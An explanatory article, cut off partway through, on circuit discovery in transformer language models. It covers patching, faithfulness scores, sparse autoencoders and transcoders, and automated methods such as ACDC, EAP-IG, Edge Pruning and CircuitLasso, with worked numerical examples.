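# Circuit discovery in generative language models: finding sparse circuits and testing whether the model uses them

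## What does it mean to find a circuit in a language model?

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or putting a plural verb after a plural subject. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training method, but no one writes the procedure it uses to choose a name or a verb. Training produces that procedure, which is spread across millions or billions of unlabelled numerical weights. Finding a circuit means identifying the few components that carry out the procedure for a given behaviour, describing what each contributes, and intervening on the model to check the description.

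### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in which researchers look for circuits are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3, then "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as "John". Researchers often use this logit difference to measure how much more probable a model makes one answer than another.

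Between the tokens and the logits, the model carries one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as the embedding of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it:

stream after a layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

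The final stream is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added at that position. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into logits. Matrix multiplication preserves sums, so each logit is also a sum of contributions from individual components, if we treat the normalisation step before the unembedding as a fixed rescaling. Much of circuit analysis relies on these decompositions.

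The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get the activations of many neurons, applies a non-linear function to each activation, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length.

Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better receive more weight. The head then writes the weighted sum of the values from these positions into the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this operation separates into two parts. The query and key matrices (the QK part) determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices (the OV part) determine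 what it copies from them and in what form. Two heads may therefore attend to the same word but copy different information from it.

### A circuit as a subgraph

We can draw a model's computation as a graph, with its components as nodes and an arrow wherever the output of one enters the input of another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph, a set of nodes and arrows that jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. The definition doesn't fix the size of a node, which may be a whole MLP layer, an attention head, a neuron, or one of the learned features described later.

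A small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given a sequence such as A B … A, these models tend to predict B. At the position of B, a head in the first layer writes that the preceding token was A. At the later A, a head in the second layer has a query that matches this information, so it attends to B and copies it to the output. The circuit consists of these two heads and the connection by which the first supplies the keys of the second.

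*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a model trained on ordinary text. The model is GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, which has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. The circuit performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

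Wang and colleagues traced this procedure backwards from the logits and found three main groups of heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and record that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They read that record and alter the queries of the third group, the name mover heads, so that these attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. The S-inhibition heads therefore affect where the name movers attend, while the name movers' OV matrices do the copying. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by passing the internal state for a name through a name mover's OV matrix and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

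The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and some of them behave unexpectedly. The induction heads signal the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word. A few heads push the output away from the right answer, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. IOI is still used as a test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit largely by hand, but automated search methods have since taken over that work.

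### Ablation and patching

Showing that a head matters requires changing its activity and measuring the effect on the output, not just observing that the activity looks relevant. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that lacks the information in question, and three choices of value are common.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple but crude, since zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps whatever is constant across the set and loses whatever varies, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. They averaged over sentences from the same templates as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names, which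 preserved the grammar and removed the duplication. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, called the donor. The component does produce this value, whereas it may never produce an average. However, the replacement also carries information specific to the donor prompt. One way to address this is to repeat the measurement with several donors; *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports tests with three donors per prompt.

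Activation patching runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, chosen to differ in the detail under study, and copies an activation from one run into the other. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. If copying one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run pushes the output back towards "Mary", that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the circuit, restricts the change to particular connections, so that it directly affects only the queries of the name movers, for example.

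These interventions can mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally move the name to the output had started doing so. From that result alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. Ablation shows how the model runs without a component, which may differ from how it runs with the component in place.

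### Scoring a circuit

The same tools apply to a whole circuit: ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. To turn the outcome into a number, researchers commonly place it on a scale between the corrupted run and the clean one:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.0 in the full model on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted prompt. When the circuit's activations are taken from the clean run and the rest are left corrupted, the logit difference is 2.2. The score is (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the two runs.

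Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used this formula to study how models choose between living and non-living continuations. One of their pairs is "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which in their design calls for a thing or an event. They computed the score for each pair, averaged the scores, and took the smallest circuit they found whose average reached 0.85. In Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, that circuit contained 1.74% of the connections. In the three other models they tested, it contained between 7 and 13%.

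The score is not a percentage, since it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, as Barez and colleagues note. In the example above, a patched value of 3.4 would give a score of 1.1. Scores above 1 can occur when a circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer. If the clean and corrupted values are close, the denominator is nearly zero and small fluctuations produce very large scores.

Papers also differ in the baseline they use. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, meaning that its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. They did not subtract a corrupted value, and by their method the example above would score 2.2 / 3.0, or 0.73, instead of 0.8. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract the performance of a model in which every node is set to its mean value. Scores from different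 papers are hard to compare unless the papers use the same baseline and type of ablation.

### From neurons to features

A circuit made of heads and MLP layers shows where a computation takes place, but a whole MLP layer does many things at once. Single neurons are a finer unit, though many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading off one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference is rare if each feature is rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single dimension.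 One can think of the first as pushing the value up and the second as pushing it down. If the two seldom occur together, a decoder that cuts off negative values can recover both almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons also arise without it, when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Under either explanation, it makes sense to look for directions in the activation space rather than study individual neurons.

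A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to find such directions. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, it rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature in the learned dictionary. Each f(x) is the strength of that feature on the current input, and is either zero or positive. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the dictionary does not reconstruct. An encoder computes the strengths from x. In the simplest design, f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c), where W and c are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the strengths that keeps most of them at zero. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 64 features per dimension for one small model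 and 8 for a larger one.

Marks and colleagues keep the error in the circuit as a separate node with no interpretation attached, rather than analysing only the part the dictionary captures. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the models performed much worse on the task, so the models needed information that the dictionary had missed.

An SAE describes an activation at one place. Applied before and after an MLP layer, it yields two lists of active features but no account of how the layer gets from the first to the second. The transcoder fills this gap. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it, for an MLP input x, by

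z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

A transcoder's equations have the same form as an SAE's, but its output TC(x) is trained to match MLP(x), the output of the layer, instead of x itself. As in an SAE, a penalty keeps few features active. The transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation rather than rewriting a representation, and its error is the difference between MLP(x) and TC(x).

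Transcoders simplify circuit analysis because the connections between their features are easy to compute. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it writes into the residual stream. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed after training, so it describes a connection that holds for every input. Connections through attention heads still depend on which positions those heads attend to. Researchers can use the same method to compute which vocabulary tokens would activate a feature, without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues obtained fragments such as "owsky",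 "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Slavic surnames.

Transcoder features also seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* is based on a later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers.

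### Two senses of faithfulness

Calling a circuit "faithful" can mean two things. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. This is behavioural faithfulness, which the formula above measures. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stronger claim that the model reaches its output by the steps the circuit describes.

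Two programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, mentions sorting algorithms as an example. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and they agree on every other list of numbers. Comparing outputs therefore can't tell us which program is running, even though only merge sort cuts the list in half.

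*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) warns that a circuit tested on a single prompt may agree with the model on that prompt while computing a very different function. Ablation adds another difficulty because it measures the circuit's performance inside an altered model. A transcoder is trained only on the MLP's inputs and outputs, so its training doesn't require it to follow the same steps between them.

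Evidence for the stronger claim must come from predictions that depend on the steps. Wang and colleagues predicted that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. They inserted "Mary had a good day" into the story, and the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

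## How is a circuit found for a task chosen in advance?

Wang and colleagues needed many rounds of patching to trace the IOI circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified a workflow common to several such projects and automated its slowest step. An analyst first picks a behaviour, collects prompts that produce it and chooses a metric for it. The analyst then decides how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. The last step is to run many patching experiments to remove every part of the model that the behaviour doesn't require. Programs can now do this step, but the circuit they find depends heavily on the earlier choices.

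### Setting up the search

One task Conmy and colleagues used is Greater-Than. The prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and GPT-2 small should continue it with a two-digit number above 17. The metric is the total probability of the numbers above 17 minus the total probability of the rest. In the altered prompts the start year ends in 01, so almost every two-digit number is a valid continuation.

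The altered prompt limits what the search can find. If a head's activation is the same on both prompts, swapping one for the other changes nothing, so the search leaves the head out of the circuit. For Greater-Than, this excludes any head that only detects that a year should come next. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" to study subject–verb agreement. The resulting circuit may explain why the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but not why it predicts a verb at all.

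The metric matters too. A logit difference or a probability difference tracks one contrast between answers. The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution P with the circuit's distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

The divergence between the two output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It requires no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any task, but it also measures changes in the output unrelated to the behaviour under study.

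The search itself usually runs over edges, the connections between components. Because every head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, each one has an edge to every later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail. To take an edge out of the circuit, the program changes only what the receiving component reads from the sending one:

input to v = Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ], summed over all earlier components u

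Here z(u) is the output of u in the current run, z′(u) is its output on the altered prompt, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Setting every i to 1 gives the full model on the clean prompt, and setting every i to 0 gives the full model on the altered prompt. The aim is to keep the output close to the full model's with as few edges as possible. There are 2 to the power of 32,491 possible subgraphs, too many to test, so all search methods take shortcuts.

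The analyst must also decide how large the circuit may be. A bigger circuit reproduces the behaviour better but is harder to understand. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance, and later studies have adopted the 85% threshold. This threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would give a larger circuit for the same behaviour.

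### Testing edges one at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it removes the incoming edges one at a time. After each removal it runs the model on the whole prompt set and computes the KL divergence from the full model. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out. Otherwise ACDC restores it, so lower thresholds give larger circuits. With τ = 0.05, ACDC discards an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.22 and keeps one whose removal raises it from 0.20 to 0.30.

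On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the known circuit. The method was less dependable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues also ran it on two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a written program, so the true circuit was known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from altered prompts. On IOI, it did worse with logit difference as its metric than with KL divergence. In one case, the order in which it visited the edges also changed the result.

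ACDC is also slow because it needs a fresh run over the prompt set for every edge. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues timed it on IOI with GPT-2 small in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). It took about 5.2 hours for 200 prompts on one H100 GPU, and over eleven hours for 400. A model with billions of parameters has millions of edges, and each run takes far more compute.

### Estimating effects from gradients

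Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with a single estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through a network computes the gradients for all its activations. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiplied this rate by the size of the change that patching would make:

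EAP score of the edge from u to v = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · ∇M(v)

∇M(v) is the gradient of the metric M with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. The calculation needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. The program ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many as the analyst wants. Bhaskar and colleagues timed EAP at 21 seconds and ACDC at five hours.

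The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the altered one, which is often false. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and the scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects. The slope of the fitted line suggested that EAP overstated the effects by about a factor of two.

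A worse failure occurs when the metric is flat around the clean activation. The gradient there is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero even if patching it would change the output a great deal. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a variant, EAP-IG, that borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend and averages the results:

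EAP-IG score = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · (1/m) Σ ∇M(v) at the input e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1 to m

Here e stands for the clean embeddings and e′ for the altered ones. Five steps (m = 5) were enough in practice, so the method takes a few times as much compute as EAP.

An invented model with two edges shows the difference. Let the activations on the edges be a and b, and let the metric be M = 0.5a + min(b, 3), so b contributes at most 3. On the clean prompt, a = 2 and b = 4, which gives M = 4. On the altered prompt, both activations are zero. Assume that both change linearly as we interpolate between the prompts.

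| Edge | True change in M when patched | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1.0 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 |
| b | −3.0 | −4 × 0 = 0 | −4 × 0.6 = −2.4 |

At b = 4 the metric is flat, so EAP discards the more important edge. EAP-IG evaluates the gradient at b = 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the last two, so the average is 0.6. The resulting score is still too small in magnitude, but it ranks b above a, and more steps would bring it closer to −3.

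Averaging over blends also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the metric. Plain EAP can't rank edges with it because the divergence from the full model is zero, its minimum, on the unpatched clean run, so every gradient is zero.

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how closely its circuits matched ones that people had traced by hand, and found that it did better than ACDC overall. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested instead whether the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and found that matching a hand-traced circuit was a poor guide to this. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had selected many heads without selecting any edge into them. Such heads receive only altered-prompt activations and contribute nothing, so the program deletes them. At 100 and 200 edges, this left an empty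 circuit. EAP had also missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the behaviour requires.

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. It ranked the few most important edges better, although its scores were no closer to the true patching effects overall. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. Gradient scores are therefore best used as a shortlist of edges to check by real ablation.

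### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and EAP judge edges individually, whereas Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, optimises the whole circuit at once. It uses the equation for removing edges given above, but lets each i take any value between 0 and 1, so a receiving component can get, say, 70% of the clean activation and 30% of the altered one. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the values of i to keep the KL divergence from the full model low and meet a target for the share of edges removed. Random noise during training pushes most of the values towards 0 or 1, and the program then rounds them to get a definite circuit.

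Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI, using circuits that kept about 3.4% of the model's edges. They found the circuits with one set of prompts and tested them with another, which earlier work had not done.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | too slow to run |
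| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning found a circuit better than guessing. Its running time barely grows with the number of prompts because the number of training steps is fixed. However, it needs more memory because it stores each component's output separately instead of adding all the outputs into one residual stream.

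The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, a code-generation model with 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that contain an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples. The instruction circuit has 1,041 edges and answers 79.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The worked-examples circuit has 1,464 edges and scores 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. Although the accuracies are similar, the instruction circuit gives the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the prompts, and the worked-examples circuit does so on 91.25%.

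The two circuits share 653 edges, over 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, and each works fairly well on the other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, but they did not establish what that mechanism is. The search took 32 H100s, and the resulting circuits still had over a thousand edges between heads and MLP layers. They examined only a small region by hand.

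### Circuits of sparse features

A short list of edges is of limited use if each endpoint does many things. Marks and colleagues therefore searched for circuits made of SAE features. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, and trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer.

The first step is to replace each activation with its SAE decomposition, including the error term. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets the program compute gradients for each feature and error term and patch them like any other component. In these SAEs, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the activations' variance.

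The next step is to score each feature and error term by its indirect effect, the change in the metric when activation patching gives that node alone its value from the altered prompt. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric might be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Patching every feature is impractical with tens of thousands at each location, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with gradients. The plain estimate was accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low. They therefore averaged gradients over ten blends, as in EAP-IG, but blended the activations instead of the embeddings. Every node whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold goes into the circuit.

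Edges get scores in a similar way. The program multiplies the change in the upstream feature by the upstream feature's influence on the downstream feature, then by the downstream feature's influence on the metric. Suppose patching lowers the upstream feature by 2, each unit of it adds 0.5 to the downstream feature, and each unit of that adds 0.3 to the metric. The edge scores −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3. For edges from one layer's residual stream to the next, the program subtracts the influence that passes through the attention and MLP features in between, to avoid counting it twice. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

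If the prompts share a template, the program averages the scores over prompts and treats the same feature at different token positions as separate nodes. For ordinary text, it sums each feature's effects over all positions before averaging. When there is no altered prompt, it estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement, from simple sentences to ones where a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on new prompts, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the features, because an error node counts as a single node but is a whole vector that can carry any amount of information. A poor SAE could even yield a smaller circuit, because its error nodes would carry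 more of the information. Faithfulness was measured only from the third layer onwards (layer 2, counting from zero), since features in the earliest layers respond to particular words that may not recur in new prompts.

The circuit they interpreted in detail handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". They raised the threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, which left 86. Some of these features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verb forms. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number there, past the plural "managers". The circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so this plausible procedure explains about a fifth of the performance. The rest depends on nodes that the higher threshold removed.

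### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

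Their procedure, SHIFT, finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. A person then inspects each feature in the circuit and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. Removing these raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The lowest accuracy among the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses) rose from 24.4% to 76%. Retraining the edited classifier on the original biased data raised this figure to 89%, close to the 91.9% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

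This result is stronger evidence for the feature labels than reading the features could provide. If the 55 features had not carried information about gender, removing them would not have stopped the classifier from relying on gender. However, SHIFT uses only the circuit's features, so its success doesn't confirm the edges between them. Marks and colleagues could not apply SHIFT to neurons because almost none were interpretable enough to judge.

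### Circuits from observation alone

Gradient methods still need a backward pass for every prompt, and with large dictionaries the cost adds up. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both gradients and patching. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model forward over a set of prompts, records the feature strengths and predicts each later feature from the earlier ones by linear regression. For an earlier location i and a later location j, it finds the weights A that minimise

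‖Z(j) − AᵀZ(i)‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Each matrix Z holds the strengths of all features at one location on all prompts. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it drives most weights to exactly zero. The nonzero weights are the edges of the circuit. The same regression, with the model's prediction or a label in place of Z(j), identifies the features that matter for the output.

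Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers from the InterpBench benchmark, whose circuits are known, using the models' own components instead of SAE features. It got 3.16 edges wrong on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Most of its errors were missing edges. It took 16 seconds per case, a third of EAP-IG's time.

The biography experiment was also repeated on larger models. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters, CircuitLasso selected features in 107 seconds and SHIFT in 908. Before retraining, the lowest accuracy for any group was 69.8% with CircuitLasso and 67.9% with SHIFT. The regression linked the features of a single layer to the profession label, so the experiment tested the choice of features and not a circuit running through several layers.

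Recorded activations can show that one feature predicts another, but not that changing the first would change the second. A transformer computes its layers in order, so a feature in a later layer can't have caused one in an earlier layer on the same forward pass, but the two may still share a common cause. Suppose a feature in layer 3 activates one feature in layer 8 and another in layer 9 by separate routes. The layer 8 feature will then predict the layer 9 feature, so a regression between those layers will produce an edge between the two. Patching the layer 8 feature would reveal the mistake, because the layer 9 feature wouldn't change.

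Yin and colleagues found links of this kind in GPT-2 small. In a circuit for judging whether sentences are grammatical, a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 has an edge to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call the link spurious and suspect that the two features often occur in the same sentences. They describe the circuit as a map of the strongest dependencies, whose weights are not exact causal effects. They tested the circuit as a whole by ablating its features, and the results were similar to those for a circuit found with gradients. Regression can therefore propose a circuit with little computation, but the circuit still needs to be tested by another method.

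### When components back each other up

Even methods that intervene on the model can miss redundant components. Suppose either of two heads can raise the correct answer's logit by 3, but the second writes to the output only if the first fails. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a method that scores heads individually gives both a zero and discards them, even though removing both lowers the logit by 3. ACDC would do slightly better. After discarding one head, it would keep the other, because removing that one too would lower the logit. Which head it kept would depend on the order of testing.

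GPT-2 small has backup heads like this, which is why ablating all the name movers in the IOI circuit barely lowered the logit difference. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits and then ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw.

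In a language model, this means patching an earlier head while holding some later heads at their clean activations, so that the later heads can't compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the fixed heads witnesses. Without witnesses, removing the name movers in GPT-2 small has an effect of 0.14, and removing their backups has an effect of 0.74, which makes the backups look more important. When the researchers averaged over different choices of witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

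Testing every combination of heads and witnesses is impossible in a large model. The paper's method, JuntaLearner, learns which combinations are worth testing. Each head has an adjustable score that sets how likely it is to be drawn. At every step, the program draws several sets of heads, patches each set as a whole and measures how far the correct answer's lead falls. It then adjusts the scores to favour heads from the sets that caused large falls. The sets start large so that a head and its backup can be drawn together, which reveals their joint effect. They shrink as training continues, to separate the heads that matter from those that were only drawn alongside them. The program may also hold some later heads fixed as witnesses at any step. It produces the final ranking from the gradients recorded during training.

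Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each method by how much removing its top-ranked heads hurt task performance, giving more weight to small sets of heads. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65. Exact patching of one head at a time averaged 0.64, EAP 0.56 and EAP-IG 0.51. Choosing the best setting for each task raised JuntaLearner's average to 0.67, but choosing after seeing the results favours the method with more settings to try.

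The gain over exact patching is therefore small, at least on these tasks. Starting with large sets helped on all three models. Witnesses had clearly corrected the ranking of the name movers, but they lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 they made the circuits more specific to their task but less faithful, and removing the circuits did less damage. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on larger models. It took at most 16 minutes on Llama, compared with 97 for exact patching, but it was slower on the two smaller models. The main experiments covered only attention heads.

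### A worked case: animacy in recent models

Punzo and colleagues applied the whole workflow to animacy in current open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B), with GPT-2 small for comparison. Many words could complete a prompt like "The victim was examined by the", so their metric can't rely on a single correct answer. It is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events.

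A language model generated the material for the prompts, and a second one screened out implausible sentences. This left 9,532 pairs that all four models' tokenizers could handle. Each model showed the expected preference on both halves of only 45–50% of the pairs. Punzo and colleagues kept those pairs and used 500 clear ones per model to find a circuit with EAP-IG. As is usual in such studies, the circuit describes only the cases where the model succeeds, which here are about half the data.

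The circuits passed several checks. Repeating the search with different samples produced nearly the same edges, and random circuits of equal size recovered almost nothing. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, while ablating other groups of 20 edges lowered it far less. Punzo and colleagues deleted the circuit and searched for a backup, but found no strong one. MLP layers mattered more than attention heads. The difference between verbs such as "examined" and "blinded" was visible in the first layer, and later MLP layers turned it into a preference for one kind of noun.

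Punzo and colleagues also tested the circuits on changed tasks. On prompts from another dataset with the same nouns, the circuits in GPT-2 and Llama chose the right kind of noun more than 90% of the time, slightly more often than the full models. Gemma's circuit did so 70% of the time and Qwen's 33%, compared with 92% and 84% for the full models. Qwen's circuit was by far the smallest of the four, and the researchers suggest that this may have made it more sensitive to the change. When they also replaced the nouns with names, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, while the full models stayed at 84% or above. A circuit that is stable and necessary on the prompts used to find it may therefore contain only the part of a mechanism that those prompts activate.

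## How is the circuit behind a single output traced?

Task-specific methods need a set of prompts that share a task, but someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may have only the prompt and the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, describes a method for such cases. It needs no altered prompts, and the user chooses only which output token to explain. The main work is training a sparse network beforehand to imitate all of the model's MLP layers.

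### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer, so a whole model needs one per layer. Models often amplify the same information at several layers in a row, and per-layer transcoders then have a separate feature for each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", this repetition produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

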